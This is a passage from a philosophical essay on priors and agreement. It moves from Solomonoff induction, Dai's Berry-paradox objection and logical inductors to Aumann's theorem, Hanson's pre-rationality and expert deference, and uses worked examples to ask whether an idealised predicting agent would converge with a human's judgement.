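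Every computable pattern is among the agent's hypotheses from the start, so Ruth can't point to one that it left out. She can object that some weights are too low, but evidence will correct those after a limited amount of prediction error. Or she can object, as Dai does, that some uncomputable possibilities deserve more than the zero probability the agent gives them, which evidence will never raise.

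Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the thread, thought the universal prior still captures a good deal of human thinking. Suppose Ruth keeps asking the agent what it expects, and rewards it according to how close its answer is to her own. Programs that compute her expectations will gain weight, so a program on the list can capture whatever people mean by expecting something. But Nesov added that the agent would recover this concept only as it applies to observations, and that human expectation is probably more general. For example, a mathematician can expect a conjecture to be true without expecting to see anything in particular.

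Whether the agent is defective for not sharing Ruth's view is a separate question. In his essay, Dai treats the wrongness of the universal prior as an objective truth that doesn't depend on how human minds work. In the comments he was less sure, and leaned towards thinking that the question of the right prior is more like the question of the right utility function than that of the right decision theory. If so, Ruth and the agent may differ as two people with different values do, without either having made an error.

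Someone who came back to the thread eight years later suggested that philosophical skill may be nearly universal while philosophical ideas are as specific to humans as their ethics. On this view, people look for simple approximations to their own ways of deciding, and the most general of these are what they call philosophy. A creature that decides differently would find different ones. (The essay still has readers. Posts that link to it include *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, from April 2026, and *The Long (Self-)Correction*, from July 2026.)

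### Berry's paradox applied to priors

Dai argued that the trouble isn't specific to the universal prior. The argument adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases such as "the smallest integer that nobody can define in under twenty words". That phrase has fewer than twenty words, so it seems to define an integer that supposedly can't be defined so briefly.

Dai takes any probability distribution P over the integers and defines *x* as the smallest integer for which P(*x*) is less than 1/3^^^3. Such an integer exists because probabilities add up to 1, so at most 3^^^3 integers can have a probability of 1/3^^^3 or more. The definition of *x* is also a short description of it. A universal distribution is supposed to give reasonable weight to anything with a short description, but P gives *x* almost none. Therefore no probability distribution over the integers is universal.

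Suppose P gives the integer *n* a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, and the limit is one in a thousand instead. Then *x* is 10, since 2⁻¹⁰ is 1/1024. The universal prior corrects this P's mistake, because a short program can find *x* for any limit that is easy to write down. But when P is the universal prior, no program can find *x* from the description, because no program can compute P.

A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* therefore said there is no reason for Solomonoff induction to count the phrase as a description. Dai agreed, but thought that a correct formal account of induction should count it as one. He asked how we could rule out uncomputable physics that would let someone build a device that finds *x* and presents it to us.

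Suppose the limit is 2⁻¹⁰,⁰⁰⁰, so that *x* has at most 10,001 binary digits and fits on a couple of printed pages, and aliens hand over a printout that they claim is *x*. The agent loses at least about 6,900 in log loss as it reads the digits. Ruth gave the aliens a one in a thousand chance of being honest, so her probability for *x* is much higher than the agent's. She can write that probability in symbols, but she can't use it to forecast the digits any better, because she can't work out *x* from its description. The probabilities that refer to busy beaver numbers are unusable in the same way.

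### Demski's responses

Abram Demski had earlier questioned whether description length alone should determine a probability. He asked Dai whether the paradox depends on assuming that it does, or only on assuming that a good prior should dominate other priors. Dai produced a version that depends only on the second assumption.

For each *n*, let *x*ₙ be the first object to which P gives a probability below 1/3^^^*n*. A new distribution, P′, gives each *x*ₙ a probability of 1/3ⁿ and divides the remaining probability in proportion to P. P′ gives *x*₂ a probability of 1/9, while P gives it less than one in 7.6 trillion, so the ratio of P′ to P is over 800 billion. For *x*₃ the ratio is at least 3^^^3/27. The ratio grows without limit as *n* increases, so no fixed constant bounds it, and P does not dominate P′.

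Demski first thought that *x* is ill-defined because of a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, which shows that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, one could construct a sentence in it equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly if it wasn't. A richer language can define truth for the first one, but defining truth for the richer language requires a third, and so on through an endless series of levels. Demski thought that *x* refers to all the levels at once. Dai answered that for any particular P, the definition of *x* needs at most one level more than P does.

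Demski accepted that this argument defeats any particular candidate. He expected that whatever turns out to be the right treatment of older paradoxes, such as "this sentence is not true", will also resolve this one. He allowed that a good theory might still be vulnerable to the argument but explain why that is acceptable. Dai thought Yudkowsky's reply about human reasoning could be read as such an explanation. When P is the universal prior, no program can compute P′, so no computable human can use P′ to forecast.

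As Demski pointed out, that reply also supports priors other than Solomonoff's universal prior. Other uncomputable distributions, including one that Jürgen Schmidhuber defined, dominate the universal prior and so also do at least as well as any computable human, up to a constant. Solomonoff's has the advantage that a program can approximate it ever more closely, given unlimited time, whereas no program can do this for Schmidhuber's.

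Dai then looked for a logical counterpart to the mixture. He proposed a language containing every truth that some computable mind can prove, arguing that computable people could never prove anything beyond it. Demski replied that this language would contain every truth that one can state, because for each truth there is a trivial computable system that has it as an axiom and so "proves" it. The difficulty is knowing which systems have true axioms.

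The same difficulty undermines the shared-computation argument when it is applied to philosophical conclusions. If the universal prior is wrong, some program on the agent's list simulates a philosopher who has seen why. Other programs simulate philosophers who defend the prior or reject it for bad reasons. If two of these programs make the same predictions, the evidence can't distinguish between them, just as it couldn't distinguish between Olga and Carla.

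### Priors over descriptions and logical statements

A halting oracle is easy to describe in mathematical language, so one remedy is to weigh descriptions instead of programs. Dai had already tried this before he told his story about the aliens. In his version, each description of an object in the language of set theory adds *n*⁻ˡ to the object's weight, where *n* is the number of symbols in the alphabet and *l* is the length of the description. With an alphabet of fifty symbols, a description a hundred symbols long adds about 10⁻¹⁷⁰. Because this is more than zero, evidence could eventually make an oracle probable.

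But he noticed that the problem returns with a stronger device. Suppose the aliens claim that their box decides the truth of any statement in set theory. By Tarski's theorem, set theory can't define its own truths, so the box has no finite description in the language of set theory and gets a weight of zero, as the halting oracle did under the universal prior.

In 2010, Nesov made a related proposal to assign plausibility to statements in a logical language according to the length of the shortest equivalent statement. A statement such as "there are exactly three objects" describes a class of mathematical structures, and that class gets the statement's plausibility. Dai raised the Tarski objection again, this time for a device that decides every sentence of Nesov's language.

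Nesov replied that most sentences are true in some structures and false in others, so one has to specify a structure before asking what the device decides. He argued that if people can single out the structure, some language can describe it, and the prior should use that language. If they can't, they are talking about a larger class of structures, which the prior already covers. Dai pointed out that for any language, there is a richer one that describes structures the first can't. Nesov thought a language that can express everything the agent cares about would be enough. Dai asked why any familiar logical language should be that expressive, and Nesov answered that the existing ones at least seemed adequate for a prototype.

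The proposal also left open how an agent would use these plausibilities. Nesov said that contradictions would get about as much plausibility as logical truths, so the plausibilities aren't probabilities in the usual sense. When Dai asked how they would help someone bet on the next bit of a sequence, Nesov called this a special case of a more general open problem.

Yudkowsky took up the Tarski objection in the discussion of Dai's list of open problems. He first argued that the device should have a probability of zero, because a device that decides every truth about a universe containing it would have to answer questions about its own answers. Dai replied that his device decides only the sentences of a particular logic, so the universe can be richer than anything the device is asked about.

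Yudkowsky then suggested that the logic might be able to describe a device that outputs "true" for a sentence if every set, taken as a model, satisfies it. Dai tried the sentence "the axioms of set theory are false". He assumed that only the collection of all sets satisfies these axioms, and that collection is too large to be a set. Every set would then satisfy the sentence, so Yudkowsky's device would output "true", while the device Dai had in mind would output "false". Yudkowsky objected that some sets might satisfy the axioms, and said he was going beyond his expertise.

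Dai wanted either a method that gives such a device a positive probability for every formal language, or a principled reason why the probability should be zero. Yudkowsky doubted that "every formal language" could mean what Dai needed it to mean. For any set of languages the phrase covers, truth for all of them together isn't definable in any of them. The same applies to Ruth, who can always move to a richer language when someone points out the limits of the last one. If she does this by a computable routine, a prior could include every language the routine reaches, but she could still ask about a device that decides the truths of them all.

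### Prices on mathematical sentences

Another drawback of a prior based on mathematical descriptions is that people often can't tell what it implies. A commenter on Dai's list gave the example of "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The continuum hypothesis is a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms neither prove nor refute. Dai thought that the phrase describes either 0 or 1, even though nobody knows which, and that a general theory of uncertainty about mathematics might show how to handle it.

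Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about what follows from the axioms of arithmetic. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that follows from those axioms, so, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a perfect Bayesian has to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Their alternative, logical induction, lets a program assign probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) presents logical induction more briefly, as a partial solution.

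The program's probabilities are the prices of shares in sentences. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the program posts a price for every sentence, and a separate, slow process publishes more theorems. Traders, which are also programs, place orders based on the prices so far. On a given day, a trader's holdings have one value for each assignment of true and false to the sentences that is consistent with the theorems published by then, using only the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all such assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

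For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem appears, the trader might lose everything it has spent. Afterwards, each share is certainly worth $1, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce such prices. For any one trader, there are prices at which it would not trade. The program combines the traders into one, including more of them each day, and sets prices at which the combined trader would not trade.

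This works only if a trader's orders change continuously with the prices. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 cents or above, no price is stable. If its orders instead change continuously from buying to selling, there must be a price at which it does neither.

The resulting prices converge to a consistent set of probabilities. They also become accurate long before proofs are found. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. For every large enough *n*, the inductor will be nearly certain by day *n* that the program's output for *n* is 0, 1 or 2, even if running the program to check would take a million years.

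Logical inductors also strictly dominate the standard version of the universal prior in the limit, so their limiting beliefs are an example of the stronger kind of prior Demski had in mind. These beliefs have a definition, so Dai's construction applies to them too and gives a further distribution that they don't dominate.

### A philosopher as a trader

Garrabrant and colleagues compare learning such patterns to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced many remarkable results without proofs. Once Hardy had verified enough of them, he could believe the next one before he could prove it. This suggests that a human's judgements could affect a logical inductor if someone turned them into a trader.

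Suppose Ruth gives a sentence a probability of *h* when its price is *p*. Let her trader buy *h* − *p* shares, or sell if this is negative. If *t* is 1 when the sentence is true and 0 when it is false, the trader's profit is

(*h* − *p*)(*t* − *p*) = ½[(*t* − *p*)² − (*t* − *h*)² + (*h* − *p*)²].

For example, if Ruth's probability is 0.9 and the price is 60 cents, the trader buys 0.3 of a share. It gains 12 cents if the sentence is true and loses 18 cents if it is false. If nine in ten such sentences are true, the trader earns an average of 9 cents per sentence.

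In the formula, the first two squares compare the market's error with Ruth's, and the third measures the gap between the market's price and her probability. Suppose the trader bets only on sentences that the published theorems eventually settle, and waits for each bet to settle before making the next. Suppose also that Ruth's total squared error on these sentences never exceeds the market's by more than some fixed amount. Then the trader's losses are bounded, and its profits grow without limit unless the squared differences between her probabilities and the prices have a finite sum. No efficient trader can exploit the inductor, so the sum must be finite and the prices must approach her probabilities.

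This is a counterpart to the agreement about observations, and it covers many judgements that aren't forecasts of anything the agent will see. But it requires an efficient program for Ruth's judgements, which is a stronger assumption than premise 1. There is also no useful guarantee of when the agreement will come. The combination may not include her trader for a very long time, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their bounds on the speed of learning as poor.

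The guarantee doesn't cover sentences that can't be proved or disproved. Suppose Ruth is 90 per cent sure of the continuum hypothesis, the market's price for it has settled at 40 cents, and her trader buys a share a day. After a thousand days, the trader has gained $600 on the assignments that make the hypothesis true and lost $400 on those that make it false. The theorems never rule out either kind, so its possible losses grow without limit as it keeps buying. It therefore doesn't count as exploiting the market, and the inductor's price can stay below Ruth's probability forever.

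Ruth's trader can still profit from how such sentences are related. Garrabrant and colleagues describe two sentences that nobody can prove separately, although there is a proof that at least one is true. A trader that buys ten shares of each, at 20 and 30 cents, spends $5. Once the proof appears, the trader's shares are worth at least $10. So Ruth's knowledge of how the sentences are related can influence the prices even if her opinion of each one doesn't.

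She may also want the inductor to generalise more boldly than it can. If she has watched a program run for a very long time, she might think that a good reasoner should get closer to certainty that it never stops the longer it runs. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can do this for every true generalisation and also have consistent beliefs in the limit. Logical inductors do have consistent beliefs in the limit, so their confidence in a true generalisation that has no proof may stay below certainty.

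Some of the mathematics behind Ruth's conclusion about priors can be traded on the market. One can state in set theory that the universal prior fails to dominate a certain other distribution, and prove it by Dai's construction. An inductor that learns from the theorems of set theory will therefore come to give this statement a probability close to 1. But "the universal prior is wrong" is not a sentence of set theory, and to conclude it from the theorem, one needs a standard for priors, such as the requirement that a good prior give some weight to anything with a short description.

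Ruth could add the word "wrong" to the language, along with axioms about which priors it applies to. Garrabrant and colleagues show that an inductor still satisfies their criterion when it assumes new axioms, so it would learn what follows from Ruth's. But it would have no independent reason to accept her axioms, which would already contain the judgement she and the agent disagree about.

In *A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference*, the philosopher John D. Norton argues that something like this happens to every formal account of induction. A complete account would contain every fact about which statements within some domain support which others, and he aims to prove that no non-trivial account does. In a draft of the same paper, he concludes that people who apply such an account must always add some inductive judgement from outside it. He also argues that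 a Bayesian can't escape this problem by choosing a prior freely, because it then returns in another form.

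## A human who tells the agent what they concluded

People usually influence each other's opinions by stating their own. If a human tells the agent her conclusion, the agent receives it as an observation. That observation can affect the agent's beliefs even if the agent gives almost no weight to the program for her reasoning.

### What her word is worth

Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that a river will flood by Friday. Going by the record of Maya, who lives beside the river, the agent expects her to affirm a claim like this 90 per cent of the time if it is true and 30 per cent of the time if it is false. She affirms it. Before she spoke, the probability that the claim was true and she would affirm it was 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability that it was false and she would affirm it was 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The agent's new probability is therefore 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24),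 or about 0.43. If she had not affirmed it, the probability would have fallen to about 0.03.

Even if Maya is certain of the flood, the agent still thinks it slightly more likely that there won't be one. Her statement triples the odds of a flood because 90 is three times 30, and her confidence matters only if it affects those two figures. If a neighbour with the same record independently says there will be a flood, the odds triple again and the probability rises to 0.69. If he is just repeating what Maya told him, the probability stays at 0.43.

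Now suppose the agent already has Maya's algorithm and all her evidence, including this morning's reading from the river gauge. It can work out that she will affirm the claim, so it gives her statement a probability of 1 and learns nothing when she makes it. Its probability for the flood may also differ from 0.43, because the figures of 90 and 30 per cent were averages over many mornings and the agent now knows the details of this one. If it knows that the gauge is jammed and Maya hasn't noticed, it might give the flood a probability of 0.1 and keep it at 0.1 after she affirms the claim.

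(Maya's algorithm can itself be valuable evidence, because it reflects forty years of watching the river. But the agent benefits from it on learning the algorithm, not on hearing the output.)

A reasoner with limited computing power, however, might need until Saturday to run Maya's algorithm, so her statement today can still raise its probability from 0.2 to 0.43. The effect can be much larger in mathematics. The definition of pi determines every digit, but someone who hasn't calculated a particular digit might give a probability of 0.1 to its being a 7. Suppose a friend then reports a 7, and this friend calculates such digits correctly 99 per cent of the time, with errors spread evenly over the other nine digits. The probability rises to 0.99.

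### Aumann's theorem

A well-known theorem seems to imply much more than a partial shift. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, even if their information is quite different. Common knowledge means that both know the probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

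For the proof, let *S* be the smallest set of possibilities such that it is common knowledge that the truth lies in *S*. The first person's information divides *S* into pieces, and she knows which piece contains the truth. Her probability for the event must be the same number, *q*₁, on every piece, because otherwise it wouldn't be common knowledge that her probability is *q*₁. Her prior probability of the event given *S* is an average over the pieces, so it is also *q*₁. By the same reasoning, the second person's probability, *q*₂, equals his prior probability of the event given *S*. So *q*₁ and *q*₂ must be equal if the two people have the same prior, but can differ if they don't.

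Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Aumann shows this with four equally likely states. For example, Anna and Ben might know that a face-down card is equally likely to be a 1, 2, 3 or 4. Anna learns only whether it is below 3, and Ben learns only whether it is the 4. Each then judges how likely the card is to be either the 1 or the 4. It is in fact the 1.

Anna has narrowed the card down to 1 or 2, so she gives the claim a probability of 1/2. Ben has narrowed it down to 1, 2 or 3, so he gives it 1/3. Anna knows Ben's probability because she knows that the card isn't the 4. Ben knows Anna's because she would give the claim 1/2 whatever the card was. They have the same prior and know each other's probabilities, yet they disagree. But Ben can't rule out the 3, and if the card were the 3, Anna would be unsure whether his probability was 1/3 or 1. So he doesn't know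 that she knows his probability.

If Ben says "one third" aloud, he tells Anna nothing new about the card, but he makes it common knowledge that the card isn't the 4. If it were the 3, Anna would now be certain the claim is false. When she says her probability is still 1/2, Ben can conclude that the card is the 1 or the 2, and he moves to 1/2 as well.

Simulating someone therefore doesn't give you common knowledge. Anna could run a perfect simulation of Ben, but it would only give her the number she already had. The agent and a human don't even have mutual knowledge, because the agent can compute her probability from her algorithm and evidence, but she can't compute the agent's, since no program can. They could fix this by talking. Aumann notes that if two people tell each other their probabilities and trust each other, the probabilities become common knowledge. But talking doesn't give them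 a common prior.

### Two people who can simulate each other

Ines and Tom have a coin that is either fair or two-headed. Ines starts with a probability of 0.5 that it is two-headed, and Tom with 0.01. They both see it land heads five times, and then someone melts it down. Five heads multiply the odds that the coin is two-headed by 32, so Ines ends up at 0.97 and Tom at 0.24.

Ines and Tom each have a complete copy of the other's algorithm and run it on the five tosses. Ines calculates that Tom's probability is 0.24, the same figure he gets, and Tom calculates that hers is 0.97. Neither calculation refers to the other person, so the simulations don't lead to an endless loop. They discuss the results, which makes their probabilities common knowledge. They still disagree because they started with different priors, which is the only difference between them.

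More tosses would have brought their probabilities together, as shared data does under the condition that Blackwell and Dubins identified. Without more tosses, they can stay at 0.97 and 0.24 forever, even though neither has misread the evidence, made an arithmetic mistake, or has information that the other lacks.

The shared-computation argument faces the same difficulty if it relies on knowledge of the human's reasoning. Ines knows all of Tom's reasoning, including his exact answer, but this doesn't commit her to his conclusion. It would affect her opinion only if she thought Tom's starting point was informative about the coin.

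The economist Robin Hanson's *Rationality Requires Common Priors* describes a simple test for this kind of disagreement. Tom tells Ines that her next estimate will be too high compared with his. If they had a common prior, she would take the warning into account, and he could no longer expect her to be too high. With different priors, he can warn her and still expect the same gap. Hanson says people plainly do disagree this way, both in the laboratory and in everyday life.

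However, their disagreements might not come from different priors. Aumann discusses the game theorist John Harsanyi's view that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. Aumann doesn't consider it conclusive evidence against this view that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily, though the theorem might seem to make it so. Each of them may think that the other has made systematic errors in reaching a probability.

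### Whether anyone's prior is special

Suppose Ines asks why she started at 0.5 and Tom at 0.01. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that the answer limits which priors they can rationally keep. His argument relies on a pre-prior, which represents what Ines would have believed before she knew which prior she or Tom would get. He proposes that if she updates her pre-prior on who got which prior, she should arrive at her actual prior. He calls this condition pre-rationality.

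Write *P* and *P*′ for the two priors, *E* for any event and *q* for Ines's pre-prior. The condition then gives

*q*(*E* | Ines has *P*, Tom has *P*′) = *P*(*E*)

*q*(*E* | Ines has *P*′, Tom has *P*) = *P*′(*E*).

If she thinks *E* would have been just as likely had the priors been swapped, the left-hand sides are equal, so *P*(*E*) = *P*′(*E*). She can therefore keep a different prior from Tom's only if she believes *E* would have been more or less likely had the priors been swapped.

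Suppose their teacher tossed a token to decide who would start at 0.5 and who at 0.01. To be pre-rational, Ines would have to believe that a two-headed coin was fifty times as likely if the token landed one way as if it landed the other, and that Tom's prior was connected to the coin only through its connection to hers. Anyone who knows about the token will find these beliefs absurd.

Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. If the disagreement comes from inherited tendencies, neither can claim to have inherited the gene that suits the actual universe, because the laws of inheritance apply equally to both. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors* he sums up the belief they would need as "my prior had special origins". He compares their situation to learning that someone put a probe in your brain a few minutes ago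 and randomly changed your prior. You would probably want to undo the change.

The main reply is that a prior's arbitrary origin need not give an agent any reason to abandon it. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses an example of Dai's in which a programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will expect coins to land heads two thirds or one third of the time. Suppose the robot gets two thirds and then learns how this happened. It believes the programmer's toss has no bearing on other coins, so it keeps expecting heads two thirds of the time, which violates no law of probability. It thinks it would have been wrong if it had received the other prior.

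According to the essay, Yudkowsky gives a more general version of the reply. No chain of unbiased steps can justify a mind completely, since justification has to stop somewhere, so discovering that a bias helped produce your prior doesn't automatically oblige you to give up that prior. Any judgement about which origins are good also depends on what you already believe.

*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with the robot, and with Dai that the condition doesn't tell the robot how to fix the problem. Hanson responded that he was proposing one constraint on rationality, and that a procedure for becoming fully rational from any starting point was too much to ask. The essay also says it is reasonable for two people to average their beliefs when they differ only by genetic chance, but not to average their values. This distinction matters if Dai was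 right to suspect that choosing a prior is more like choosing a utility function than choosing a decision theory.

I think Hanson's argument is strongest between people like Ines and Tom, who could easily have received each other's priors. It is much weaker between a human and the agent. The human got her prior from evolution and upbringing, while the agent gets its prior from a mathematical definition, and no common process might have swapped them. Hanson states his conclusion more generally, for any agents who agree enough about the origins of their priors. But even if it covers a human and the agent, it shows only that they should have the same prior, not that the agent should adopt the human's.

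### Deferring to an expert

Ines could agree with Tom without sharing his prior if she treated him as an expert. Philosophers call this expert deference, and Haim Gaifman analysed it in 1988. As Gallow defines it in *Local and Global Deference*, you defer to an expert if, for every claim *A* and every number *n*, your own probabilities satisfy

*C*(*A* | the expert's probability for *A* is *n*) = *n*.

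Whether the agent adopts an expert's probability depends on the agent's own probabilities before it hears from her. Suppose the agent gives the flood a probability of 0.2 and Maya announces 0.8. To reach 0.8 as well, the agent must go from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 4 to 1, so it must already have thought Maya sixteen times as likely to say 0.8 if there will be a flood as if there won't. If it thought her only three times as likely, it moves to 0.43. Both responses are correct Bayesian updates from different priors.

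The agent can't both defer to Maya and know beforehand that she will say 0.8, unless its probability is already 0.8. If it defers, its probability has to be the average of the numbers she might announce, weighted by how likely each one is. At 0.2, for example, it might expect her to say 0.8 with probability 1/4 and 0 with probability 3/4. So an agent that defers to her and can simulate her perfectly will agree with her before she speaks. It learns her number from the simulation and adopts it because it defers to her, which the simulation alone wouldn't make it do. Hanson's pre-rationality condition has nearly the same form. It requires Ines, in her pre-prior, to defer to her own prior but not to Tom's.

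An agent can satisfy the condition above and still disagree with the expert once it knows all her probabilities. In Gaifman's example, there are three possible worlds, numbered 1 to 3, and the agent gives each a probability of 1/3. In each world, the expert divides her probability equally between the actual world and the next one, with 1 following 3. In worlds 2 and 3, she therefore gives a probability of 1/2 to the claim that the actual world is 1 or 2. If the agent learns only that her probability for this claim is 1/2, it will give the claim 1/2 too. It would likewise match her probability for any other claim, so it satisfies the condition. But if the agent learns all her probabilities at once, and they are split between worlds 2 and 3, it can tell that the actual world is 2, while she is only 50 per cent sure of that.

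Gallow proves that such cases are the only ones in which you can defer to an expert's probability for each claim without deferring to her whole set of probabilities. He concludes that the difference between the two kinds of deference doesn't matter for philosophical purposes.

The example also shows why full deference to a human is a strong requirement. If you learn an expert's probabilities and adopt all of them, you are certain that they are hers, so she must be certain of that too. Humans are rarely that sure of what their own opinions are, let alone of how good those opinions are. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call experts modest if they aren't certain that they deserve deference. They argue that the most popular principles of deference become inconsistent for modest experts, while the usual fix lets you defer to someone you regard as an anti-expert.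 They propose a principle between the two.

### What would justify deferring to a human

Dorst and colleagues show that you satisfy their principle exactly when you always expect the expert's estimates to be more accurate than your own. So a natural test for whether the agent should defer to Maya is whether it always expects her estimates to be more accurate than its own.

We can score each estimate by its squared distance from the truth, counting a flood as 1 and no flood as 0. The agent gives a flood a probability of 0.2, so it expects its own error to be 0.16. If it thinks Maya will say 0.8 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and that a flood will follow 80% of the time when she says 0.8 and never when she says 0, then it expects her error to be 0.04 and has good reason to adopt her estimate when she reports it.

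This reason no longer applies if the agent already has her evidence and her algorithm. If it knows she will say 0.8 but still assigns a probability of 0.2, it expects her error to be 0.52, more than three times its own. An ideal reasoner that knows everything she knows will attribute any remaining disagreement to a mistake of hers. A limited reasoner may still defer to her, because she may have finished a calculation that it hasn't.

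The agent can learn from the human's record to defer to her, if its prior gives some weight to deferring. The universal prior does, because one of the programs on the agent's list reads the probability she announces and uses it as the forecast. Like the predictor that learned to trust the box, this program contains none of the human's reasoning. Suppose it is 40 bits longer than a program that ignores her and gives every claim a probability of one half. Suppose also that she always announces 0.9 or 0.1, and that claims turn out true at those rates. The program that copies her then gains about half a bit per claim on average, so the two programs have equal weight after about 75 claims.

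Trusting her doesn't require adopting her probability, either. *Local Trust* describes an overconfident forecaster whom you should still prefer to let decide for you, if you have to choose before hearing her probability. Suppose she announces 10, 75 or 95 per cent equally often, and the claims turn out true 10, 70 and 99 per cent of the time. You can buy a ticket for 72 cents that pays $1 if the claim is true. If she buys for you whenever her probability exceeds 72 per cent, you lose an average of 2 cents when she says 75 and gain an average of 27 cents when she says 95. Letting her decide is better than always buying or never buying. But if you hear her say 75 before you choose, you shouldn't buy the ticket.

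Such a record covers only claims that somebody eventually checks. Maya's success with floods gives the agent some reason to trust her about droughts, but the agent can't find out how often she is right about halting oracles or the correct prior. Its designers could give it a different prior that makes it defer to her about such claims. They would have reason to do so only if they expected her to be more accurate about them than the agent would otherwise be, and they would be judging that by their own priors.

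## Agents with different reference machines or limited computing power

According to premise 2 of the shared-computation argument, the agent gives every computable predictor some weight. The human predictor's weight depends on the reference machine, which may differ between two ideal agents. An agent that could be built can't satisfy the premise, because no program can give weight to every computable predictor.

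### Two programming languages

Call the two reference machines Ash and Birch. Both can run any program, so Birch can run a translator that reads Ash programs and carries them out. If the translator is *c* bits long, a human predictor that takes *L* bits on Ash takes at most *L* + *c* bits on Birch. Its weights on the two machines therefore satisfy

*w*(Birch) ≥ 2^(−*c*) · *w*(Ash).

A translator in the other direction gives the opposite bound, so the two weights differ by at most a constant factor. The same is true of every other predictor, and so of the mixtures. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) rescales the weights to add up to exactly 1, which can double the exponent. Because of results like this, specialists have usually treated the choice of machine as largely unimportant, according to *Realism about the external world* (2026).

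But a constant factor can be very large. Suppose a device gets exactly four of every five answers right, and a woman gives each answer a 0.8 probability of being right. On Ash, her predictor's program is 20 bits longer than the coin-flip predictor's. On Birch, her predictor also needs a 200-bit translator, which the coin-flip predictor doesn't need. If each agent considers only these two predictors, the agents' forecasts are as follows:

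| Answers so far | Ash agent's forecast of a right answer | Birch agent's forecast of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.504 | 0.500 |
| 75 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.799 | 0.500 |
| 750 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| 790 | 0.800 | 0.633 |
| 800 | 0.800 | 0.754 |
| 825 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

The woman gains 0.278 bits per answer on the coin-flip predictor, so the 200-bit translator delays the Birch agent by 719 answers, or about a month at one answer an hour. Over that month, the Birch agent accumulates about 139 more log loss than the Ash agent (200 times 0.693), and afterwards the gap stops growing.

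The delay occurs only because the translator lengthens one program and not its rival. If it lengthened both by 200 bits, the ratio of their weights would stay the same. A real Birch agent would also have Laplace's rule on its list, and unless that rule needed the translator too, the agent would reach 0.8 long before the 790th answer. So the translator can cause such a long delay only if the woman knows something that short Birch programs can't learn from the same record.

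### When the two agents' forecasts converge

Each of the two mixtures dominates the other, so Blackwell and Dubins's condition holds in both directions. The philosopher Sven Neth explains in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that each agent therefore gives probability 1 to the claim that the two agents' opinions about the entire future will converge, provided they use versions of the mixture whose probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier case of the human and the agent, only the human had to expect agreement.

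If the observations come from a computable process, random or not, both agents' forecasts approach the true probabilities and so approach each other. But Sterkenburg notes that for any two predictors of this kind, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge. Even on those sequences, the agents' probabilities can differ only by a limited amount on average. A factor of 2²⁰⁰ allows a difference of about 15 per cent per observation over a thousand observations, and only 0.014 per cent over a million.

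Agents with different reference machines can still disagree when they have little data. In Neth's example, an agent has seen ten 0s. On an ordinary machine, the program that prints 0s forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then 1s. On a strange enough machine, the order is reversed, and an agent that uses it expects a 1. The eleventh symbol will be strong evidence against one of the two machines, but before it appears, the theory gives no reason to prefer the ordinary one.

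### A machine designed around the human

Rathmanner and Hutter point out that for any string, there is a universal machine on which its shortest program is one bit long. One can do the same for a person's forecasts by changing an ordinary universal machine so that the single bit 0 means "forecast as Maya would" and the machine runs whatever follows a 1 as an ordinary program. Maya's predictor then has a weight of at least one half, and every other program is one bit longer than before.

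For a billion-bit human predictor, the constant in the dominance bound falls from about 693 million to 0.69. The new mixture gives any string at least half the probability that the ordinary mixture gives it, so the new agent's total log loss is at most 0.69 higher than the ordinary agent's on any observations. If Maya forecasts well, the new agent's loss may be much lower.

This agent starts out close to Maya's opinions only because its designers chose a machine that favours them. The shared-computation argument was supposed to derive agreement from the presence of her reasoning among the agent's hypotheses. But everyone else's reasoning is there too, including that of the neighbour who dismisses her views, and his friends could design a machine that gives him the one-bit program. The two agents would then start out disagreeing about whatever Maya and the neighbour disagree about. Using the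 special machine to argue that an ideal reasoner should side with Maya is therefore circular.

The designers may have good reasons to trust her. But a weight of one half favors her as much as a record of beating her competitors by nearly a billion bits would, and nobody has such a record.

Later evidence can still outweigh her head start. Suppose she gives every answer from a device a probability of 0.8 of being right, and the answers alternate between right and wrong. A coin-flip predictor with an eleven-bit program starts with 1/1,024 of her weight and overtakes her after 32 answers. So the choice of machine can make the agent agree with her early on, but whether that agreement lasts still depends on premise 4.

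One remedy is to allow only natural machines. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest calling a machine natural if it has a short translator on an agreed reference machine. Maya's machine would fail this test if the reference machine were any ordinary computer, because the translator would have to contain Maya. But people haven't agreed on a reference machine, and Rathmanner and Hutter admit that choosing the most natural machine as the reference would be circular. They think the exact choice matters little as long as the machine is intuitively natural.

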